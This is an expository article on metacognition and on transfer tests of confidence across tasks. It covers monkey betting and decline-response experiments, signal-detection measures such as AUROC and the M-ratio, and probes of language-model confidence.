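# Transfer of confidence judgments across tasks as a test of domain-general metacognition

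## What a transfer test of confidence is and how confidence is scored

Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to guide behaviour. A student does both when she skips the exam questions she feels unsure of and returns to them later. Psychologists have studied this ability in people for more than a century and in other animals since the 1990s. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly looked for something like it in language models. Much of this work bears on whether a subject judges its own accuracy using one signal for every task or separate signals for different tasks. In a transfer test, a researcher sets up a way of expressing or reading confidence on one task, then checks whether it still works on another.

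The first-order task in such an experiment is the one whose answers the subject judges, such as picking the longest line or answering a trivia question. A confidence judgment is any response that expresses how likely the subject's own answer is to be right. People can give a rating, but animals cannot, so researchers offer them a wager (a large or small stake on an answer) or a decline response, which lets them skip a test, usually for a small sure reward. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sets four conditions for metacognition in a broad sense: a first-order behaviour that the researcher can score, variation in how well the subject performs it, a second observable behaviour that could reflect monitoring, and an explicit check that the two behaviours correlate. Monkeys, rats and a dolphin have met all four conditions, but this does not establish which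 mechanism produces the behaviour.

The dolphin experiment that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995, the first of its kind, illustrates the problem. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200. Its accuracy fell as the lower tones approached 2,100. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it more often as the tones neared 2,100 hertz. The dolphin may have felt unsure and acted on the feeling, or it may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom earned a reward. Pitch and difficulty rose together, so its choices fit both explanations. Hampton's remedy is to test the animal on a new range of tones, with 3,100 hertz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should decline the hard trials there at once,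 whereas one that has memorised which tones to avoid would have to learn a new set by trial and error.

### Public and private cues

Pitch is a public cue, one that an observer could use as well as the subject. A private cue is an internal state that only the subject can access. Hampton explains the difference with two questions a psychologist might hear. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do it for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes from your general expertise, and the friend's guess would be about as accurate as yours.

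A new task removes the public cues that belonged to the old stimuli. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, predicts that a monkey relying on a private state such as uncertainty will use the decline response correctly on the new task straight away, while one that relied on particular displays will have lost the basis for its choices. With enough rewarded trials, an animal could learn new stimulus cues, so Brown taught the monkeys each new first-order task without the decline response, then brought the response back and scored the first session.

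Other public cues remain useful when the task changes. Subjects often take longer over answers that turn out wrong, and they may waver between the options first. They produce these cues themselves, but an observer could see them too. Suppose a monkey has learned to bet low after a slow answer in a perceptual task. If slow answers also tend to be wrong in a memory task, the same habit will produce good bets there without access to any private state. Hampton raises this objection to the best-known case, in which monkeys transferred their betting from a perceptual task to a memory task.

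A subject may also decline a test without using any cue. When the decline option appears on the screen with the possible answers, a subject that isn't strongly drawn to any answer is more likely to press it because no other response competes strongly with it. Hampton calls this response competition, and researchers can exclude it by asking for the confidence judgment before or after the test. Asking before the subject sees the test also prevents it from using hesitation over the options as a cue. Any cue that remains after such controls may be private, but researchers infer this by ruling out alternatives, and Hampton concedes that the list of alternatives is probably incomplete. A private cue also need not be conscious, although some theorists have treated shared confidence as evidence of consciousness.

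Transfer tests differ in how much the new task has in common with the old one. Judging the length of an arc has far more in common with judging brightness than remembering pictures does. Researchers group first-order tasks into domains, classes of tasks that draw on similar abilities or knowledge, but studies define these domains differently. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) treats visual perception, memory and general knowledge as three domains. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) counts general-knowledge questions as a test of semantic memory, alongside tests of episodic memory, visual perception and executive function. A claim that confidence is "domain-general" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks the researchers compared.

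### Three designs

In behavioural transfer, a subject that has learned to bet on its answers, rate its confidence or decline trials in one task must itself apply that response correctly to a new task without retraining. Success shows that the subject found something in the new task that could guide the old response, whether a private state or a public cue. Failure is harder to interpret, because the subject may lack a common signal, or it may have one and not realise that the familiar response applies.

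In cross-task correlation studies, researchers measure how well each person's confidence separates right from wrong answers on two tasks, then test whether people who score higher on this measure in one task also score higher in the other. A positive correlation suggests that some shared resource limits both scores, but that resource could be attention or motivation. The design doesn't literally test transfer, because it doesn't show that people carry anything from one task to the other.

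Baer, Ghetti and Odic (2021), in *Perceptual and Memory Metacognition in Children*, distinguish two easily confused claims, that the ability to judge one's own accuracy is correlated across tasks and that confidence comes in a common unit. In the experiments they cite for a common unit, people say which of two answers they feel surer of. Adults, and children as young as six, do this as well when the answers come from different tasks, such as judging number and judging emotion, as when both come from the same task. This is good evidence that people can compare confidence across tasks, but it leaves open whether someone who is a good judge of their own memory is also a good judge of their own eyesight, because confidence could have the same unit in both tasks and still track accuracy in only one.

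In decoder transfer, the experimenter fits a classifier, called a decoder, to brain or model activity recorded during one task, so that it predicts whether an answer is right or how confident the subject is. The experimenter then applies the decoder, unchanged, to activity from another task. If it still works, the activity in both tasks carries related information in a similar format. The subject may not use that information, so a decoder can transfer even when the subject's behaviour does not. The reverse can also happen, for instance if the subject uses a signal that the decoder missed.

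Language models suit this design because researchers can record all of their internal activity. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. To build a probe, a researcher has the model answer several thousand questions on a subject such as geography, saves the activations for each answer, and marks each answer right or wrong. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the correctness direction. A truth direction, by contrast, separates true statements from false ones, whoever made them. The researcher then freezes the weights and uses them to score the model's answers in a held-out domain, such as arithmetic, that was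 not used to fit them. Probes are one of several approaches, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists measures based on a model's internals separately from those based on its confidence. Researchers can also run a behavioural transfer test on a language model by training it to state its confidence or decline questions on one subject and then testing it on another.

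### What two tasks might share

When a bet, a rating or a decoder works on a second task, there are at least three possible explanations. One is that the tasks may share a domain-general signal, an internal state that tracks the chance of being right in the same form in both. Baer and colleagues compare this idea to a t test, which takes many kinds of data, from maths scores to measures of social bias, and gives a result on one standard scale. A brain or a model could likewise convert the faintness of a line or the weakness of a memory into an estimate, on the same scale, of the probability of being correct.

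The tasks may instead share only the rule that turns a signal into a response. A monkey could have learned something like "decline when the evidence is weak" and apply it to visual evidence in one task and memory strength in another, without any internal state common to both. Brown leaves this possibility open, noting that memory strength could guide choices in a memory test but not judgments of size or brightness. Conversely, a subject may have a common signal and still fail a transfer test because the new task requires a different threshold, or a response the subject has not yet connected to the signal.

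The third candidate is an outward cue, such as slowness, that goes with errors in both tasks.

Some findings are hard to assign to any one of the three. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which confidence "leaks" from one answer to the next, so that a confident answer raises the next rating, even when a perceptual question follows a memory question. They take this as a sign of related units of confidence. But a tendency to stay near the last point used on the scale would also produce this effect, and that tendency is part of the rule for responding, not the signal.

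### Sensitivity, calibration and AUROC

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of right answers. Confidence ratings can have perfect sensitivity and very poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who reports 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. Sensitivity is perfect because every right answer gets a higher rating than every wrong one. But if the participant gets 70 answers right out of 100, calibration is very poor, since the average stated confidence is 99.7 percent.

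A standard formula puts a number on miscalibration. Group the answers by stated confidence, and for each group take the stated probability f, the proportion of right answers a, and the number of answers n. With N answers in all,

C = (1/N) × Σ n(f − a)²

and a perfectly calibrated subject scores zero. In the example, the 70 right answers add nothing and the 30 wrong ones add 0.99² each, which gives C = 0.29. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that such a check needs confidence in the form of probabilities. A rating of "4" has no meaning outside its experiment, and the same goes for a large bet. Transfer studies that use bets therefore measure sensitivity.

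Suppose a subject answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and places a large or small bet on each answer before learning the result.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 60 | 10 |
| Small bet | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 |

The subject bet large on 60 of the 70 right answers, a rate of 0.86, and on 10 of the 30 wrong ones, a rate of 0.33. These are called the type 2 hit rate and the type 2 false alarm rate ("type 1" refers to the first-order task). If the bets carried no information about which answers were right, the two rates would be equal.

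The usual way to combine the two rates is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the larger bet in 1,200 pairs, the bets are equal in 800, and the wrong answer has the larger bet in 100. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 400) / 2,100, or 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can also be found by plotting the two rates as a point on a graph, joining the point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and measuring the area underneath, which is (1 + 0.857 − 0.333) / 2 = 0.76. A longer rating scale adds points to the curve, because each level serves in turn as the boundary between low and high confidence.

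Decline responses have to be scored differently, because a declined test has no answer to score. Researchers make the test compulsory on some trials and compare accuracy on those trials with accuracy on the tests the subject chose to take. If the subject declines the tests it would probably get wrong, it should be more accurate on the chosen tests.

### Why difficulty matters

AUROC rises when the first-order task gets easier, which is a serious weakness when comparing two tasks. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a subject who performs at chance. This subject gets half the answers right by luck, and can't tell which ones they are, however good their self-knowledge is.

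Signal detection theory describes the dependence exactly. In its simplest version, each of two kinds of stimulus produces an internal reading that varies from trial to trial, and the subject answers according to which side of a boundary the reading falls on. First-order sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, in standard deviations of the trial-to-trial variation. Researchers estimate it as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of the second kind that the subject labels correctly, F is the share of the first kind that the subject mislabels as the second, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A subject who gets 70 percent right and favours neither answer has d′ = z(0.7) − z(0.3) = 1.05.

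An ideal observer's confidence depends only on how far the reading lies from the boundary, with no information lost. With a d′ of 1, this observer gets 69 percent of answers right and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84 percent right and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Its self-monitoring is perfect in both cases. A researcher who trained a confidence response on the easier task and tested it on the harder one would see the AUROC fall from 0.80 to 0.66, and might mistake the difference in difficulty for a partial failure of transfer.

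One solution is to match the tasks in advance. Baer and colleagues aimed for 70 percent accuracy on both a memory test and a test of which shape was bigger. They set the sizes of the shapes separately for younger and older children, and accuracy was 69 percent on memory and 71 percent on shapes. The other solution is to correct the score afterwards. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence judgments. Dividing it by the subject's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the subject used all the evidence behind the answers when judging confidence, and 0.7 means that 30 percent of it was lost.

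The subject in the table bet large on 86 percent of its right answers and a third of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same 70 percent accuracy, also betting large on a third of its wrong answers, would bet large on only about 58 percent of its right ones. If the subject favoured neither answer and erred equally often on both kinds of stimulus, its meta-d′ is about 2.6 and its M-ratio about 2.5. A ratio above 1 means that the bets drew on information that the answers did not, as when someone notices a slip a moment after making it. Response time could also supply such information, so a high M-ratio does not prove that the subject has a private signal.

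Correcting for task performance can change the conclusions drawn from confidence scores. Servajean and Servajean had three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) make two-way judgments about sentences in three tasks and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Across models and tasks, AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed from task to task, while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing than DeepSeek had when judging whether a phrase was positive or negative. In studies of people, AUROC's dependence on task performance can also produce a misleading correlation between tasks. Mazancieux and colleagues warn that if people who are good at one task tend to be good at another, their AUROCs may correlate even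 when the tasks share no metacognitive ability. They had planned to use AUROC but switched to the M-ratio for this reason.

The M-ratio depends much less on task difficulty than AUROC does, but it is unstable over time. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUROC rose by an average effect size of 2.29, which is very large, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18, a slight overcorrection for difficulty. But even with 400 trials per estimate, the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement. The M-ratio also suits two-choice tasks best. Researchers can apply it to open questions by relabelling answers as right or wrong, but its underlying assumptions may then fail. This is one reason to keep using AUROC for language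 models and to match the difficulty of the questions instead.

### Habits of confidence

A subject can also carry a level of confidence from task to task without carrying any sensitivity. The subject in the table bet large on 70 of its 100 answers. Suppose another subject also gets 70 right and bets large 70 times, but at random. On average, its large bets fall on 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so it bets large at a rate of 0.7 on both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. Winnings do not reliably show whether a subject has sensitivity. If a large bet wins or loses three tokens and a small one wins or loses one, a subject that always bets large earns 120 tokens, compared with 140 for the skilled bettor in the table and 40 for a subject that always bets small. Large bets earn more than small ones whenever accuracy is above half, so an animal or a model has an incentive to learn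 to bet large and to keep doing so on a new task.

People do seem to have such habits. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, the general level of confidence correlated at 0.52 between two tasks across 473 people, while the M-ratio correlated at only 0.09. Part of that gap may come from noise, according to the study. Rahnev's figures support this caution, since average confidence had a day-to-day reliability above 0.86, about twice that of the M-ratio. Habit can also affect AUROC, which Fleming and Lau recommend as free of bias in theory. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, their AUROCs went up, with an average effect size of 0.51.

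Brown saw an extreme version in two monkeys, which chose the decline response on every trial that offered it in their first session with a new task. Brown suggests that they may have found the task confusing, in which case declining was a sensible response to uncertainty, or that they may not have known how to use the decline response and fell back on one option. These data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because the monkeys declined easy and hard trials alike.

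## Monkeys carrying bets and decline responses to new tasks

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) trained rhesus macaques to bet on their own answers in perceptual tasks (*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*). The monkeys then bet appropriately in a new perceptual task and in a test of working memory, which requires holding information in mind for a short time. Only two monkeys took part, and before the memory test they had practised betting on their answers about the length of lines, the number of items in a display and the size of circles.

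The memory test ran on a touchscreen. A monkey saw six photographs, one at a time, and then nine photographs together, one from the original six and eight new ones. It had to touch the one it had seen before, and guessing would be right one time in nine. Before finding out whether its answer was right, it chose between two icons. If it chose the high-risk icon, it won three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. If it chose the low-risk icon, it always won one token. When a monkey had collected enough tokens, it received food.

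### When a high-risk bet pays

Let p be the probability that the monkey's answer is right. A high-risk bet wins three tokens with probability p and loses three with probability 1 − p, so its average value in tokens is

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

The low-risk bet earns one token whether the answer is right or wrong. The high-risk bet earns 6p − 3 tokens on average, where p is the chance of being right, so it earns more than the low-risk bet only when p is above 2/3. A monkey with a 60 percent chance of being right should therefore bet low, even though its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

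With these stakes, betting the same way every time earns less than betting skillfully. With 70 right answers out of 100, the skilled bettor from the earlier table would earn 180 tokens, compared with 120 for always betting high and 100 for always betting low. If accuracy drops to 50 percent, always betting high earns nothing, while always betting low still earns 100. So a monkey that learned to bet high on an easy perceptual task would earn less by continuing to do so on a memory test that hard than by switching to low bets.

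A real monkey may not switch at exactly two thirds. If it dislikes losing tokens, it may bet high only when the odds are better than that. It would then bet high less often, but its metacognitive sensitivity would not necessarily change.

### Bets on memory

On the first day of the memory test, the monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, a news release about the study, describes the correlation between bets and accuracy as strong. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the bets carry no information about accuracy. For the skilled bettor with 70 right answers, it would be 0.52. Like the AUROC, it depends partly on how hard the first-order task is. With only two animals, the study can show that a rhesus monkey is able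 to carry bets from perception to memory, but not how common the ability is.

Kornell and colleagues also let monkeys ask for help while learning to press four pictures in a fixed order. A hint marked the next correct picture, but a monkey that took one received a banana pellet instead of an M&M for finishing the sequence. Over four sessions, the monkeys asked for fewer hints as their unaided performance improved. This is evidence that monkeys can seek information when they lack it. But they had to learn how to request hints, so the result isn't a second case of transfer.

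In the memory test, the monkeys bet after answering, when they might already have noticed their own hesitation. Morgan and colleagues (2014) took two macaques that had learned to bet after answering and had them bet before a memory test on whether they would pass it. One succeeded immediately, and the other succeeded after the researchers eliminated a bias in its responses. The memory task stayed the same and only the timing of the judgment changed, so the result concerns how flexibly monkeys can use a bet more than how many domains they can use it in.

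### The first trial of a new problem

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) worked with four monkeys that had learned to use a decline response, called the "uncertain response" in the paper. The researchers added this response to two first-order tasks the monkeys already knew, without training them to use it there.

One of these was two-choice discrimination learning. A monkey sees two objects, one of which the researcher has arbitrarily chosen to earn a reward. On the first trial the monkey can only guess, so it has an even chance of being right. If the object it chose earned a reward, that object is correct, and if not, the other one is. An experienced monkey can therefore know the answer from the second trial onwards, until the researcher introduces a new pair of objects and it has to guess again.

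The first trial is useful for a transfer test because even a skilled monkey cannot know the answer. The second trial uses the same objects, so if the monkey declines the first and accepts the second, their appearance can't explain the change, as the pitch of a tone might explain a dolphin's choices. The monkey has had a chance to learn the answer between the two choices.

Washburn and colleagues report that the monkeys were significantly less likely to use the uncertain response on trials where they might know the answer, and all four animals contributed to this result. The other task, which involved matching pictures with mirror images, also reliably makes monkeys uncertain. This is good evidence that the monkeys had not merely memorised particular stimuli to avoid. It is weaker evidence for a private cue, because a pair of objects the monkey has never seen is also visibly unfamiliar, and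 an observer who had watched the earlier trials would know that too.

### Training the decline response on circle size

Brown's thesis, followed in 2017 by an article by Brown, Templer and Hampton, shows how transfer developed as the same monkeys took a series of new tests. Twelve male rhesus monkeys began with a task about size. Four circles appeared in the corners of a touchscreen. The target was always 100 pixels across, and the three distractors were all bigger or all smaller than the target by the same amount. The difference was 24 pixels at the easiest of five levels. At the hardest there was no difference, and the computer designated one circle as correct, so a monkey could do better than one in four only by luck.

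On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could touch a tick to take the test or a thumbs-down to decline it. On the remaining third, the test was compulsory. A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong one brought a blank screen for a while, and declining earned one pellet. Counting only pellets, taking the test earns more on average than declining if the monkey's chance of being right is above one half. The time spent in front of a blank screen raises that threshold. At the hardest level, taking the test earns half a pellet on average, compared with one pellet for declining.

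The monkeys learned to use the decline response slowly. Each had at least 20 sessions of 180 trials, or at least 3,600 trials, with the response available on size judgments. Brown lengthened the blank-screen penalty for some monkeys that were not using the response appropriately, and the penalties eventually ranged from half a second to four minutes. To pass, a monkey had to decline at least 30 percentage points more often at the hardest level than at the easiest, averaged over five sessions. Eight of the twelve monkeys passed. The results below come from those eight or fewer, so they describe animals already selected for using the response well.

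Even these eight monkeys declined tests mainly according to difficulty level. Their overall accuracy was higher on the tests they chose than on compulsory ones because they had skipped many of the hard tests. Within a level, accuracy did not differ significantly between chosen and compulsory tests (p = .79). A monkey that sensed when its own perception had failed might have skipped those trials and done better on the rest. Brown suggests that trials at the same level varied too little for this to show. That is plausible, but it means the size task alone cannot distinguish a feeling of uncertainty from a learned response to how similar the circles looked.

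### Five transfers in a row

The first new task tested brightness, and the monkeys had to pick a grey square of a fixed shade from lighter or darker ones. The second used arcs of different lengths, and the third used circles containing a pattern of dots rotated by different amounts. In each new task, the monkeys had to reach 85 percent accuracy at the easiest level before the decline response became available again.

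The last two transfer tasks tested memory. A monkey saw one of four clip-art images, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to find that image among all four. Difficulty depended on the length of the wait, and because every test displayed the same four images, the monkey could not judge it from the display. The monkey chose whether to take or decline the test while it was on the screen in one version, and before it appeared in the other.

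The table gives results from the first session with each new combination. Each p value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if difficulty had no influence on declining. The last column gives the average difference between the hardest and easiest levels divided by how much that difference varied between monkeys, calculated from the test statistics that Brown reports. This figure was 2.21 on the size task at the end of training.

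| New task | Monkeys | Effect of difficulty over all five levels | Hardest level against easiest | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | p = .08 | p = .13 | 0.61 |
| Arc length | 7 | p = .06 | p < .05 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 7 | p < .05 | p < .05 | 1.06 |
| Memory, choice during the test | 7 | p < .01 | p < .01 | 2.94 |
| Memory, choice before the test | 6 | p < .01 | p = .06 | 0.99 |

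As a group, the monkeys failed to transfer the decline response to the brightness task. They declined 69 percent of the tests they could decline, compared with 40 percent on the size task. Two monkeys declined all of them, but the other six still declined about 59 percent on average. Five of the eight monkeys declined more tests at the hardest level than at the easiest, but the effect of difficulty is significant only without the two that declined everything. Excluding those two helps show what the other six did, but it removes two clear failures to transfer.

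The evidence on arc length was mixed, and Brown treats rotation as the first robust success. The last column suggests a less sudden change. The standardised differences for arc length and rotation are close to each other and to that for the memory test with the choice made in advance. That memory test missed significance on the same comparison, with one monkey fewer. With six to eight animals, the estimates are rough, and a small change in the data can move a result across the p = .05 threshold.

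A stricter question is whether declining improved accuracy on the tests monkeys chose to take. Accuracy was higher on chosen tests in each of the last four transfers, but the difference was significant only for rotation. It was close to significant for the memory test with the choice on screen (p = .06) and less close for the choice made in advance (p = .12). These comparisons had little power because a monkey that declined every test it could had no chosen tests to score.

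### How strong is the step to memory?

The transfer to memory is the most striking result, because the monkeys had previously used the decline response only when judging what was on the screen. Comparing stimuli directly had helped in all four perceptual tasks, but it could not help once the sample had disappeared. Yet the monkeys declined more often as the delay grew longer, and this increase was more consistent across monkeys than the increase with difficulty in any earlier transfer.

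Declining also rose with delay more consistently than accuracy fell. For the memory test with the choice on screen, the statistic comparing the longest and shortest delays was 7.77 for declining but only 2.45 for accuracy. For rotation, the same seven monkeys had shown the reverse pattern, with 2.81 for declining and 7.50 for accuracy. Accuracy in a single session is a noisy measure, which may account for part of this. The monkeys may also have responded to the wait itself. Delay is a public cue, since an observer with a stopwatch could also predict which tests were harder.

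Brown thinks this unlikely because delay played no part in the perceptual tasks, so the monkeys could not have learned there to treat it as a signal to decline. This argument has some force for the first memory transfer. But the monkeys had already completed at least 20 sessions of the memory task without the decline response, and could have learned then that long waits often ended without food. They would then have needed only a general rule such as "decline when a reward is unlikely".

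The argument is weaker still for the choice made in advance. Asking in advance rules out hesitation over the answers and competition between responses as cues, as Brown intended, but it doesn't rule out the delay. Before being tested this way, the monkeys had to practise declining in the ordinary memory task until they again showed a difference of 30 percentage points between the longest and shortest delays. Any monkey that learned to decline after long waits during this practice could have done the same when it had to choose in advance.

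The monkeys did worse when they had to choose, before seeing the test, whether to take it. Brown suggests this was because they had more practice at choosing with the test in view, and because seeing the test may have given them useful information, such as a sense that one of the images was familiar. If familiarity did help, the monkeys may have used several cues, some of them private, and lost part of this information when the test was out of sight.

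Successful transfer also doesn't imply that a monkey judges itself equally well in both domains. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studied four macaques that expressed confidence through how long they were willing to wait for a possible reward. All four showed metacognitive sensitivity in both perception and memory, but the paper concludes that the ability was highly domain-specific. It compared the monkeys' abilities in the two domains and did not test transfer.

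### Why transfer improved

If the monkeys had used a domain-general signal from the start, the brightness task should have been easy, since it had the same layout, symbols and pellets as the size task. Brown proposes that a private signal of uncertainty may have been present all along but was less noticeable than the display's appearance. During training on size alone, the monkeys could rely on the display. As they met more tasks, what they had learned about any one set of displays became less useful, while uncertainty continued to predict failure in every task. The uncertainty signal would then have gradually come to control the decline response.

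This account fits the order of the results, including the surprisingly better transfer to memory, the most different task, than to brightness. It also fits Kornell and colleagues' experiment, since their monkeys had bet in three perceptual tasks before they succeeded on memory. On this view, varied training taught the monkeys that the response was about uncertainty, which they could already sense.

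Brown raises two simpler explanations, which remain possible. The monkeys may have become more skilled with the decline response through practice. They may also have been startled to see a familiar symbol in an unfamiliar task, and become less so each time it happened. Their heavy use of the decline response in the brightness task fits the second explanation well.

The group also changed. One of the two monkeys that declined every brightness test left the study before the arc test because he worked too slowly. His departure alone would tend to improve the group's average. Another monkey left before the final test, after his accuracy on compulsory memory tests fell to chance.

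The order of the tasks is a larger problem. Every monkey went from brightness to arc length to rotation to memory, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the task. Perhaps rotation was a better task for showing transfer and would have produced the same result had it come first. Giving different monkeys the tasks in different orders would test this. A comparison group with the same number of trials on size alone would show whether variety matters or only practice. Without such groups, the improvement is compatible with Brown's account but doesn't rule out other explanations.

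### What "without retraining" leaves out

In these experiments, "without retraining" means only that nobody taught the monkeys to use the response on the new task before the session that counted. The monkeys did have earlier training. After each first session, Brown's monkeys kept practising with the decline response on the latest task until they used it well. By the time they reached the memory task, they had met the standard on all four perceptual tasks. Before the arc test, they also went through at least eight rounds of review, each with one session on size, one on brightness and one on arcs without the decline response.

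Brown tailored some adjustments to individual monkeys. For one that had declined every test, Brown varied the number of touches needed to collect the sure pellet. The number doubled after any session in which the monkey declined more than 70 percent of tests and halved after any in which it declined fewer than 30 percent. Brown later applied the same rule to a second monkey. This was a sensible way to stop the monkeys from always choosing the same option, but it also trained them to keep their decline rates within a useful range.

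The monkeys' earlier studies also count as training. Six of the original twelve had already done a metacognition task by hand. It may have been similar to a task from the same laboratory that Templer describes in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. In that task, monkeys could decline a memory test, and they continued to do so appropriately when the researchers changed the test in two ways that weakened memory and one that strengthened it. A memory test with a decline option would not have been entirely new to a monkey with this history.

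Monkeys in large samples with less varied training have bet less impressively. Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, began with 17 capuchins and five rhesus macaques, all familiar with matching pictures from memory. The monkeys had to bet before the memory test. During training, only one bet was available on each trial, so the monkeys could learn what each bet was worth. Eighteen monkeys then chose freely between a high and a low bet. Over 2,000 trials each, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two bets, and as a group they preferred to bet high. Across the whole experiment, most monkeys bet much the same way on every type of trial.

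Beran and Friedlein suggest a limit on metacognition, or a willingness to settle for a strategy that is good enough. Their stakes make the latter easy to believe. A high bet earned four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second wait for a wrong one, while a low bet earned two pellets or a 10-second wait. The high bet therefore brought more food at any level of accuracy, and its only drawback was 20 extra seconds of waiting after an error. If a monkey values those 20 seconds at k pellets, the advantage of betting high is

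2p − k(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above k/(2 + k). With k = 1, the break-even point is one third. A monkey that had forgotten the picture completely, and had a one-in-four chance of guessing it, would lose only a quarter of a pellet by betting high. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys, with a one-in-nine chance, would lose about three and a third tokens by betting high on a guess instead of taking the sure token. Indifference to the stakes is a poor guide to whether an animal can tell what it remembers when the stakes barely matter.

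Learning within the test session could also be mistaken for transfer. Brown's monkeys received food or a blank screen after each answer, and a perceptual session of 180 trials included 36 at each difficulty level. A monkey that learned quickly could have started the session not knowing when to decline and ended it with a fair idea, and its average across the session would look like weak transfer. The same concern applies to a first day of betting, but less to the first trial with a new pair of objects, before the monkey has had any feedback on that pair.

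Scoring only a monkey's first choice with each display would largely remove this problem. But the brightness task had only nine kinds of display (a lighter and a darker version at each of four levels, plus one with no difference), so each monkey would contribute just nine choices. Researchers can instead withhold or delay feedback, which lets them use a whole session without teaching the animal which displays to avoid.

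## Experiments that test whether learned cues explain the monkeys' transfer

Even delayed feedback can't remove what a monkey learned before the test. Some researchers argue that ordinary learning of this kind can account for most of what others call metacognition in animals. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) describe a model with no monitoring process. It assumes that an animal perceives stimuli noisily and gives whichever response has earned the most reward for the stimulus it perceives. In most of the tasks researchers have used, the model reproduces the two usual signs of metacognition, which are declining more tests as the task gets harder and being more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones.

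At least one researcher accepts this objection to their own results. In 2007 Foote and Crystal reported both signs in rats, which judged whether a noise was short or long and could decline the test for a smaller, certain reward. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, now thinks such data are not enough to show metacognition. Crystal assumes that an animal has memory, associative learning and other ordinary processes, then asks whether its behaviour requires metacognition as well. If a model without metacognition can produce the same data, the behaviour doesn't require it. The model need not be correct in detail, as long as something like it could have produced the results.

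### A model that declines without monitoring

The model Crystal relies on most came from J. David Smith's group, which has done much of the work supporting animal metacognition. In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) fitted a version of it to about 3,000 trials by a macaque named Murph. Murph saw a box of lit dots and judged whether it was sparse (levels 1 to 30) or dense (levels 31 to 60). A right answer earned food, a wrong answer led to a timeout, and declining to answer simply brought up the next trial.

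On each trial, the model's reading of the display is noisy, so level 10 might register as anything from 8 to 12. Each response has a strength that depends on how well it has been rewarded. "Sparse" is strongest for the emptiest boxes and "dense" for the fullest, and both weaken towards the middle, where the animal has made more errors. Declining always has the same consequence, so its strength is the same at every level, and the model selects whichever response is strongest.

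Suppose, for illustration, that the "sparse" response has a strength of 1 at level 1 and loses 10 percent of its strength with each step up, while the decline response has a strength of 0.1 at every level. At an impression of 22, "sparse" has a strength of 0.11, so the model answers "sparse". At 23, that strength falls just below 0.1, so the model declines. It continues to decline up to 38 and answers "dense" from 39 onwards.

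Noise makes the model more accurate on the tests it chooses than on compulsory ones. Suppose a display is at level 28, so the right answer is "sparse". On a compulsory trial, the model is wrong whenever noise pushes the impression above 30. When it can decline, it answers only if the impression is 22 or lower, or 39 or higher. Noise lowers the impression to 22 more often than it raises it to 39, so most of the model's answers are right. Even if Brown's monkeys had shown this advantage within a difficulty level on the size task, the result would therefore not have ruled out this model.

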